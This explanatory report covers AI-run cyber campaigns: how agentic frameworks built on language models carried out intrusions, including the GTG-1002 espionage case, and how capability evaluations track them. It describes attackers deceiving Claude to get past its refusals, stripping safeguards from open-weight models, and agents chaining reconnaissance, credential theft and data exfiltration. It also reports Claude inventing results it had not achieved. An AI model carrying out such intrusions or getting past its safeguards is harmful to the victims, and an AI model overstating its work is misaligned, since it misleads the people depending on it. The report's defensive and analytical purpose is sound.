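# AI-run cyber attack campaigns and the pace at which AI systems are tested

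## What is an AI-run cyber campaign, and what does it mean to test for one?

A cyber campaign is a set of intrusions into computer networks that one actor runs against several targets for one purpose, such as stealing bank customers' data or spying on ministries. In an AI-run campaign, software built on a language model does most of the hands-on work, while people choose the targets and approve key steps. The first documented case was an espionage operation in September 2025. The AI company whose models the attackers used estimated that 80–90% of the effort was automated (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). By November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous incidents" of AI-driven intrusion at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, though it gave no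 count (CISA, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, 2026).

Over the same period, AI companies, government institutes and security firms have built tests to find out in advance whether a model could carry out such an attack.

### The stages of an intrusion

A hypothetical chain of forty dental clinics has a head office and an IT staff of three. A criminal group that wants patient records to sell or hold to ransom chooses this chain as its target because the records are valuable and the defences are probably thin.

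In the next stage, reconnaissance, the group lists every machine that the chain exposes to the internet and finds a website, a gateway for staff who work from home, and an online booking system. The booking system runs old software with a security flaw. The software's maker released a fix two months ago, but nobody at the chain has installed it. The group uses the flaw to get in. At this point it can run its own programs on only one server, which holds tomorrow's appointments but no patient records.

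Security specialists call everything after this point post-exploitation, and in this example it is most of the intruders' work. They search the booking server for passwords and find one that an administrator left in a maintenance file. It doesn't work on the payroll system, but it gets them into a file server at head office, where they find a second password that opens the records database. Moving between machines in this way takes them from the edge of the network to its centre. They then copy the records to a computer they rent abroad.

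Bengio and colleagues describe much the same sequence, which they call the "cyberattack chain". They add that attackers work to keep their access while they pursue their aim, which may be destruction instead of theft. Real intrusions are messier than the dental example because attempts fail, and much of the skill lies in working out why an attempt failed and deciding what to try instead.

Each stage also gives the defender a chance to stop the attack. CISA recommends long-established measures against AI-driven intrusions, and they apply closely to this example. Prompt repairs would have closed the booking system to the attackers. A second login factor would have made the administrator's password useless on its own, and internal network boundaries would have blocked access from the booking server to the file server. CISA reasons that AI tools let attackers move faster, attack more targets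 and try a wider variety of routes, but don't change their techniques or the flaws they exploit.

### Chatbots, scanners and agents

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. If the group attacking the dental chain has only a chatbot, a person has to paste in each error message, read the suggestion and type the command. The group still needs somebody who can follow the advice, and the intrusion can go only as fast as that person works.

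Automated scanners, which are much older, run a fixed list of checks against thousands of machines and report the matches. A scanner could have found the unrepaired booking system in minutes, but it would have stopped there because its fixed list wouldn't cover what to do with a password in one administrator's maintenance file.

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools, reads the results and chooses its next step towards a goal. In a cyber attack, it can scan a network, exploit a flaw it finds, search for passwords and, if a payroll system rejects one, move on to a file server, without a person acting between steps. To do this, the model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

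Model and scaffold are separate things, and attackers can get them from different places. ARTEX, an attack tool that spread widely in autumn 2026, is all scaffold. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), it contains no model of its own. It connects to models from outside providers and turns a goal in ordinary language into commands, which its agents then execute. A user who wants a stronger attacker can therefore connect a stronger model and leave the rest of the tool alone. CISA's term for software of this kind is "agentic offensive framework". (Both US agencies write "super intelligence agents" where most of the field writes "AI agents". They mean the same software.)

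According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, these frameworks differ from a competent human intruder in that they work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy, so defenders can spot them easily, though the NCSC warns that future frameworks may put more weight on stealth. It found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited, and no capability in the tools that a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

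A case from 2026 illustrates the difference in speed. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* cites Google's threat researchers, who described attackers whose agents broke into a cloud system and then stole login details on a large scale. The agents handled the theft from planning to execution, and the whole attack took less than six hours. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* reports that the same researchers saw attackers generally moving that quarter from typing prompts into chatbots to building AI into their operations.

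People can still be in charge of an "AI-run" campaign. On 5 December 2026 the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to agentic frameworks in general, and in the cases its notice covers, people still pick the targets and supervise the runs, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The term covers everything from an agent that stops for approval at every turn to one that is given a goal and works alone for hours.

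It also matters where the model runs. Most of the strongest models run on their makers' servers, so the maker can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, so its maker cannot monitor or withdraw it. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers with a capable open-weight model can work entirely offline, beyond any oversight, and that users can remove its built-in protections by further training. According to Martin's report, the NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Because an open-weight model cannot be withdrawn, a test can change the maker's decision only before release.

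### What a capability evaluation is

A cyber capability evaluation measures how well a model can carry out attacks when it tries. Testers give the model a scaffold, a task that resembles part of an attack and a limit on time or cost, and count how often it succeeds. They must be able to check the outcome. For the dental chain, they might build a copy of the network, put a marked file in the records database and see whether the agent retrieves it. Real evaluations run from capture-the-flag exercises, which are short puzzles, to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack harms nobody.

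Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find the limit of its ability. A separate test is needed to measure how much of that ability a member of the public could reach. OpenAI published results of both kinds for its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. In the capability tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the safeguard tests, which used prompts designed to get round the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A high refusal rate is a poor measure of what the public could do with an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals.

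Bengio and colleagues note that a model's capability score may be too high because its training data included the test. The score may also be too low because the testers failed at elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Outside groups have reportedly improved the scaffold around some models and found more cyber ability than pre-release tests had shown. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a passed one, because it shows only that the model did not manage the task with that scaffold and budget.

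Developers run these evaluations on their own models, usually before anyone else can. Governments have set up institutes to run them, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a leading example. Outside firms run them too. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes how the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

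Release decisions depend on the results. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyber ability if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its safeguards, and planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions first.

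Governments don't release the models, so they use the results differently. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk by an institute researcher, presents the ranges as a way to inform protective measures and possibly regulation. The results also inform warnings to defenders. In December 2026, after AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that their calculation of risk had changed. A dental chain, for example, can respond to such a warning by installing security updates sooner.

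### Three clocks

All of these decisions rely on the test result still being accurate when somebody acts on it. Evaluation tempo is how often, and how quickly after a change, people retest models and defences. A tempo is fast or slow only relative to the speed of the things testers are trying to track, which gives three clocks to compare.

One measure of pace is how fast model ability grows. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems lost track of their position and failed to recover from simple errors, so they did not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests on a network with much stronger defences and no deliberately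 planted way in. Both models broke into it in every run that finished. Researchers also express this growth as a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert.

The second measure of pace is how quickly attackers adopt new tools. ARTEX's developer posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, describing it as a tool for authorised security testing. According to the FBI, criminals were using it by August, within weeks of its release. The developer withdrew it in October, but others already had copies and it kept spreading.

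The third clock measures how long a round of testing takes, which can be roughly estimated from the AISI result. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute needed five months to design, build and secure the range. It then spent four days, ending on 13 November, testing GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of the model's release, and published the results 18 days later, about two weeks after OpenAI's launch. The models solved the range the first time the institute used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

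Defenders still have to act after a round of testing is published, and their own tests also go out of date. If the dental chain pays a firm to probe its network every June, its 2026 result predates ARTEX. The network may be unchanged since June, but far more people can now find the way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments for this sort of reason.

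Whether testing keeps up depends partly on how far attackers lag behind the most capable models. AISI tested the newest closed models with their safeguards off, which ordinary attackers cannot buy, while the real incidents the NCSC describes involved cheap open models. A test that takes six months to build and publish gives useful warning if attackers need a year to obtain the capabilities of today's best models, but if they need only three months, the warning arrives after the attacks have begun.

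## What did the first documented campaign show?

In mid-September 2025 a monitoring system at Anthropic flagged suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for letting Claude models write and run software. Over the next ten days investigators traced the activity, closed accounts as they found them and warned the affected organisations. They concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into "a handful". Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, gives the fullest account of the group, which the company calls GTG-1002.

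Nearly everything the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic, through the report, a shorter blog post, interviews with staff and sworn testimony to Congress. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told a December 2025 hearing that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The public heard of the campaign about two months after the company detected it.

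### The framework around Claude

The attackers built a scaffold, which Anthropic calls an autonomous attack framework. Within it, Claude broke each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude Code, known as sub-agents. A job might be to scan a network, test a password or sort stolen data. The framework tracked each intrusion's progress and used the results to set the next jobs.

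The sub-agents used common open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which professional testers also use. The attackers connected these tools to Claude with the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. Anthropic found little custom malware. The group had put its programming effort into making existing tools work together.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation and that people did it. Once the framework existed, an operator could enter a target, click a button and let it run.

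### Six phases, from target to stolen data

People played the main role in the first phase. They chose and entered the targets, and they deceived Claude about the purpose of the work because Anthropic trains it to refuse harmful tasks. The framework then started Claude on several targets at once.

The second phase was reconnaissance. Claude listed each target's systems, studied how users logged in and looked for possible weaknesses, keeping the work on each target separate. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the internal network and identified the databases and other valuable systems. Anthropic describes all this as nearly autonomous. Klein's account adds one human step, in which Claude sent a person the list of what it had found and waited for them to review it before probing for weaknesses.

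Anthropic gives a timed example from the third phase, in which Claude looked for flaws and exploited them. Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote a program to exploit it, confirmed that the program would work and wrote a report. A person read the report and approved the attack. Claude then broke in and began exploring the internal network. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the person's took two to ten minutes.

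In the fourth phase, Claude collected passwords and digital certificates from inside the network, tried them on other systems, and worked out on its own which systems each one opened, much as the intruders did in the dental example. People reviewed the credentials and decided whether Claude could use them on especially sensitive systems.

Anthropic's other timed example comes from the fifth phase, data collection, where Claude had the most freedom. Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, worked out its structure and extracted account details. It identified the accounts with the most privileges, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. This took two to six hours. A person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the final choice of data to take. Claude had already created the hidden account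 and downloaded the data by then, so the reviewer seems to have had more control over what the group kept than over what Claude did in the database.

The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside the others and needed no human input. Claude kept records of the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack. An operator could use these records to resume an interrupted intrusion or pass it to a colleague. Anthropic saw signs that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

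If the shorter reviews followed the shorter runs, a person in these two examples spent roughly three to six minutes for every hundred minutes that Claude worked. Neither example includes the time spent building the framework or shows how often someone had to restart a failed run. In its blog post, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions over a whole campaign, while AI did 80–90% of the work. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one operator.

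Anthropic's case for autonomy rests largely on speed. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. The company's blog post first said "thousands of requests per second", which it corrected a day later. No human hacker could keep up that pace, but an ordinary scanner could, so speed alone doesn't show that Claude was making decisions. Anthropic also found a large gap between the amount of data going into Claude and the amount of text coming out, which is better evidence. That gap fits a model that reads stolen files and acts on them much better than one that writes explanations for a person to follow.

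### The extortion case that came before

Anthropic presented GTG-1002 as an escalation from a criminal case it had described three months earlier in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). In that case, a criminal used Claude Code to run an extortion operation that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data that Claude had copied, rather than locking victims' files as ransomware gangs usually do.

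Claude scanned thousands of remote-access gateways to find weak ones, and helped collect passwords and move through networks during live break-ins. It also read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note to suit each victim. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic's report also mentions occasional demands above $500,000.

In November, Anthropic wrote that people in the extortion case were "very much still in the loop", directing the operation, whereas GTG-1002's operators stepped in much less often. In August, however, it had written that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions" in the extortion case, including how to get into networks and which data to take. These descriptions could both be true if the criminal directed the operation throughout but left many of the choices to Claude. In that case, Claude's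 autonomy increased less between the two cases than the November wording suggests.

The change in the surrounding software is easier to see. The extortionist gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, including preferred methods and a cover story, and then directed it. GTG-1002's framework moved intrusions from one phase to the next, ran several at once and saved the state of each over several days.

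GTG-1002's operation was more automated than the extortionist's, but it doesn't appear to have claimed more victims. It hit a handful of organisations, while the extortionist may have hit 17 or more. The two had different aims, though. The extortionist attacked any vulnerable networks a scan found, while GTG-1002 targeted particular organisations, many of which were probably better defended.

### Invented results

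Claude often overstated its findings. According to Anthropic, it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

False results especially hamper an intrusion because each step builds on earlier ones. If an agent wrongly records that it has a working password for a database, everything it plans on that basis will fail, and somebody has to trace the failure back to the bad entry. The more often this happens, the less time the attacker saves by using an agent.

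How much it matters also depends on how easily the attacker can check. Software can test whether a password works. GTG-1002's framework already had a component that used the target's response to confirm whether an exploit had succeeded. Judging whether a document is secret or valuable is harder to automate, and spies need to do this more than most attackers do.

Anthropic published no error rate, but Michael Coates, a security investor who once led security at Mozilla, cited a Stanford test from the same period in his statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security. In that test, on a live network, an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten human participants, and 82% of the vulnerabilities it reported were valid. An agent can evidently be useful to an attacker even when nearly a fifth of its findings are wrong. Both the campaign and the test involved models from 2025, and such errors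 are probably less of an obstacle now, since the models AISI tested in 2026 completed long simulated attacks.

Graham also told the hearing that the attack still needed a person's approval at several points and used only techniques that security practitioners already knew.

### The dispute over the report

Outside researchers began criticising the report within a day, and some doubted that the models could do what Anthropic described. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why attackers should get such obedient, competent work from models that frustrated everybody else.

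There was already some evidence against this view. CyberScoop pointed out that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier in 2025 with a public version of ChatGPT, and had used it to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The objection weakened further when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. None of this proves what happened in September 2025, but the account no longer looks technically implausible.

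Other critics accepted that Claude had done the work but questioned what it had added. Ars Technica reported that many researchers compared AI's contribution to Metasploit and SEToolkit, hacking toolkits that are decades old. The researchers considered these toolkits useful but didn't think they had made hackers much more capable or their attacks much more severe. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new.

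Anthropic doesn't dispute the point about techniques, but replies that the attackers chained them together in a new way. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors each used, yet received the maximum risk score of 100. The paper attributes the score to the group's use of an agent to link many stages into one operation and decide what to do next. Anthropic's reply is reasonable, since Metasploit leaves those decisions to its user. But the score is Anthropic's own and already includes a rating of how much the model contributed, so it isn't independent evidence that the orchestration mattered.

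Anthropic has published no comparison of the campaign with what a human team, or the same group using conventional automation, could have done. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had actually sped up, where the model had hallucinated or how often people had stepped in. The timed examples and the later testimony address only a little of this criticism.

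The low success rate is also hard to interpret. SC Media put it at roughly 10–17%, or three to five break-ins among 30 targets. (CyberScoop mistakenly reported that the group had breached at least 30 organisations.) Ars Technica asked whether the attackers would have done better with more human involvement. The rate isn't enough to tell, because some targets were major technology companies and government agencies that may have defended themselves well, and Anthropic cut the campaign short. A group that can attempt many intrusions with few people may also accept a lower success rate.

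Readers have to take Anthropic's word for the number of break-ins. The company says its investigation "validated" the handful of intrusions but doesn't explain how. Claude's records would be a poor guide, because Claude sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened.

Defenders complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that help others recognise the same attacker. Without them, an organisation that suspected it was a target had nothing to search its records for. Beaumont said that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a security consultant known as "Kostas T", who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that the company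 had not answered a request for technical information.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to release them publicly. Graham later testified that the recipients included other AI developers. These statements counter the suspicion that no indicators existed, but they don't help companies outside those agreements. Those companies may not have lost much, since the attackers used common tools that defenders can already detect, as Beaumont himself observed. Anthropic has since been more open in at least one case, publishing indicators for a Russian espionage operation in its September 2026 report.

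Descriptions of the attack's autonomy also varied. Anthropic had described an attack "without substantial human intervention", but Klein told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". When Republican leaders in Congress asked the company to testify, they called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). This milder wording fits the six phases better.

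Anthropic said in November that it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but its report gave no reasons. SC Media criticised the omission and noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the finding. Klein and Graham later said that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets matched China's known interests. They added that the operators kept Chinese office hours, with lunch breaks, and stopped for Chinese holidays. Klein said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose.

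Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use a closely monitored American model instead of a Chinese one, and suggested that they may have wanted to be noticed. Graham said they wanted the best model available. The public evidence makes Chinese involvement plausible, but outsiders can't check most of it. By September 2026, Anthropic was attributing the campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group.

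Some critics thought the company was advertising. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Anthropic does have interests here. It ended the report by recommending AI for cyber defence, and Graham used his testimony to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But the disclosure was also embarrassing, since it showed that attackers had got past Claude's safeguards and broken into major organisations, and Graham repeated the main claims under oath. Chris Krebs, another former head of CISA, took the report seriously. He warned in Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* that attackers were probably abusing other companies' models in the same way. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, took a middle position, arguing in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that even people unimpressed by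 current AI hacking would be foolish to assume it wouldn't improve.

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, later added the campaign to ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' techniques and campaigns, which security teams use widely. The campaign appears in version 19, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 28 April 2026. In the entry, MITRE attributes the operation to "a likely China nexus espionage actor" and matches Claude's actions, one by one, to known techniques. The entry is not independent confirmation, because its only two references, listed in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, are Anthropic's report and Anthropic's blog post.

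## What have attackers done with open models and free agent tools?

Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 because every request to Claude passed through its servers. During 2026, other attackers built similar set-ups from free software and open-weight models. The best-documented case involves one Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai, in southern China. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described it on 30 July 2026.

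Unit 42 had unusually direct evidence because the operator's own agent had started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed the operator's whole workspace to the open internet. Unit 42 could read the agent's session logs, the target lists and the attack scripts, so it didn't depend on an AI company's account.

The operator used Hermes Agent, a free scaffold that let an AI model run commands and reuse saved procedures. The model came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' files. The operator sent the model instructions through the messaging app Telegram. One saved procedure was for using FOFA, a search engine that lists machines connected to the internet.

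### The session of 7 May 2026

One log covers a single session on 7 May. It contains an initial task from the operator, and Unit 42 recovered no later instruction. The agent therefore seems to have made its later decisions on its own, though a message could be missing from the records.

The agent began with Langflow, a program for building AI applications. Langflow had a critical flaw that somebody had already published code to exploit. The agent downloaded the code, used FOFA to find 84 Langflow systems and scanned them. It identified one vulnerable system, but the attack needed at least one of two optional settings, and the system had neither.

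The agent then gave up on Langflow, noting that few systems were online and that the number it could exploit was "probably 0". To find a flaw that affected more machines, it counted the exposed systems for ten product families, searched GitHub for popular attack code from 2026, and compared the candidates. It chose n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, partly because many GitHub users had bookmarked the attack code for it. FOFA listed 647,017 n8n systems worldwide, including 25,209 in China.

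The agent worked out which versions of n8n had the flaw. It then sampled about 100 of the Chinese systems and checked roughly 40 of them, most of which didn't respond. Three ran vulnerable versions, and one of those had web forms that looked exploitable, but the forms required a login. The agent reread the attack code, saw that it worked only on forms open to the public, and scanned more than 50 other systems for a public form. It found none, and the log ends there.

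The agent twice recognised that an attack had failed, gave a correct reason and changed its plan, which an ordinary scanner can't do. This log contains no invented successes like those Claude sometimes reported to GTG-1002. But the agent never got into a system, so the session provides no evidence about how well it would have handled the later stages of an intrusion.

Unit 42 argues that the agent only narrowly failed, because the targets' settings stopped it and systems with weaker settings would have been open to attack. The small sample gives this argument some support. Nobody has published the proportion of Chinese n8n systems that were exploitable, but if it was one in a hundred, a random sample of 100 would have missed all of them more than a third of the time, while the full list would have contained about 250. The agent may therefore have failed because it checked so few systems,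 which Unit 42 thinks it did to save computing costs.

### What the operator did by hand

All the confirmed damage came from separate attacks that the operator carried out manually. The operator stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a gateway that staff use to log in remotely, and ran commands on 11 systems that used Marimo, a programming notebook. The operator also attacked nine web servers and three VPN gateways, but Unit 42 did not confirm any break-ins there. The operator focused most on a government body in Malaysia, attacking it repeatedly over several days. The true number of victims may be higher, because the operator deleted a file that listed further targets.

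The operator attacked the three Citrix victims by hand, but some summaries credit the agent with this work. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) describes an attack on 460 targets, largely without human intervention, in which the agent obtained login cookies from three compromised systems. Those systems were the Citrix victims, and the figure of 460 includes both manual and autonomous attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* opens by describing an attacker who used language models to compromise systems, though a later heading correctly mentions manual exploitation.

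Unit 42 makes the mistake easier by writing in its own summary that the workflow confirms "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability", even though the log ends before the first break-in. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes, but gives no calculation. The figure looks high, since a competent person with a script could check 40 systems in an afternoon.

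Silent Lynx, an established espionage group, later used the same combination of tools. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, November 2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK found an exposed server belonging to the group, which held stolen government documents. The group's operator used Hermes, mostly with DeepSeek models, and gave it orders in Russian through Telegram. The agent helped with reconnaissance, collected data and erased traces from compromised machines. This operation succeeded, although the agent automated only some of the work.

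### DeepSeek and Claude Code in one attack

Attackers can also combine products from different AI companies. Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company found in June, again because the attackers had left a directory open. The directory contained 2,431 files, including hundreds of records of AI output. DeepSeek-v4-pro did the reasoning, including planning attacks and writing scripts. Claude Code ran the commands, kept sessions going and divided the work into parallel tasks. It also built and refined copies of login pages for stealing passwords.

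Claude Code is Anthropic's scaffold, and Hunt.io doesn't make clear whether any Claude model was involved. If DeepSeek supplied all the answers, Anthropic would have had few or no requests to inspect, and counting the case as "misuse of Claude" would be misleading.

The attackers broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and into two companies in Taiwan. In Thailand, they took a database of government employees' names and national identity numbers. In Afghanistan, they gained access to citizens' complaints to the government. They also scanned more than 5,890 government machines across ten countries. Hunt.io found scans and unfinished copies of two local government websites in the United States, but no confirmed intrusion there.

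People seem to have remained closely involved. The attackers left test entries in the Thai system, which Hunt.io interprets as signs of hands-on access, and the inconsistent file names suggest that several operators worked independently. Hunt.io doesn't report any timings or how much of the work the AI did, so the campaign can't be compared closely with GTG-1002.

Hunt.io considers the evidence consistent with a China-based attacker, but it names no group and doesn't call the operation state-run. A summary by the security company Deepwatch goes further, describing the attackers with "high confidence" as suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators. An intelligence service might well choose many of the same targets, but the attackers also went after payment companies, and Hunt.io's evidence doesn't justify Deepwatch's stronger claim.

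In September, Hunt.io published a second case, *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026). This operator used different infrastructure and tools and had different targets, but had also built commercial AI models into the attacks. The targets included the historical archives of the Kuomintang, one of Taiwan's main political parties.

### Free attack frameworks

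Hermes is a general-purpose agent that the Zhuhai operator adapted for hacking. Other attackers start with software made for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to try to break into its systems. ARTEX is the best-known framework of this kind, but attackers have used several others.

CyberStrikeAI is one of them. In *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, Zorz (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company Kaspersky into attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in manually through a database server, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. After that, they installed a small program on a victim's machine. The program contained no AI and carried out commands that a language model sent from the attackers' server.

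The agent secured lasting access and examined the machine within two minutes of being installed. It spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it moved to other machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour. The attackers controlled the network's main administrator accounts three to four days after they installed the agent. The timed steps add up to about six hours, so the agent may have spent much of the remaining time waiting for a person.

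The Zhuhai agent failed to get in during the May session, so that session didn't show what an agent could do after a break-in. This case does, because the CyberStrikeAI agent started from a compromised machine. It did well, but its targets were schools and universities, many of which have small security teams.

Researchers at TrendAI found CyberStrikeAI running with 44 agents in a campaign against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). Acronis' *BOSSAI* reports that another single operator built a system of 12 agents and targeted organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. The number of agents is a poor measure of autonomy, because a designer can divide the same job among 3 agents or 40.

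The evidence about HexStrike, which connects models to security tools, is weaker. According to notes for the podcast episode *Same AI, Different Mission*, Google found that the Chinese hacking group APT31 had mentioned HexStrike in requests to Google's Gemini model while looking for weaknesses in specific US targets. But the group had made up the scenarios in those requests, so the requests don't show that HexStrike was used in a break-in.

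Attackers used PentAGI, another free framework, in two of the criminal and activist operations that Anthropic described in September. Anthropic says public frameworks like it reproduce much of the scaffold that GTG-1002's operators had to build themselves, so a free download saves the next attacker much of that work.

The Zhuhai agent failed, but by November Google was reporting an attack that had succeeded. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system called exploit_agent that worked quickly but left conspicuous traces. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that state-backed groups and criminals were increasingly adopting multi-agent frameworks, mainly to speed up intrusions. "First fully automated" is Google's description, and other companies may define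 full automation differently.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Attackers still use closed models even though free tools are available. Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and all the attackers in its cyber section used Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

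The fastest operations came from criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker then copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

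A French-speaking activist working alone targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, tracking 42 targets and breaking into at least 14. The activist's agents copied about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The activist then built a site where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

In two espionage cases, agents did work that supports an intrusion. A Russian group that targeted Ukrainian and European governments used agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to alter and rebuild it until it was no longer detected. People intervened mainly to adjust the instructions behind these workflows. A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, ran agents that searched network equipment for unknown flaws. One workflow produced more than a dozen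 possible flaws in a month, though it is unclear how many would have worked.

Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. In all these operations, people made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the results. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't represent ordinary misuse of Claude.

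### Sellers and stolen access

Some criminals buy AI access instead of building their own set-up. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), sellers such as Xanthorox repackage commercial models and present them as their own. A customer who pays for a private criminal model may therefore be sending requests to a mainstream company that can inspect them.

Other sellers cheat their customers more directly. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also installed software that stole the customers' Anthropic logins, and sold those logins to other resellers.

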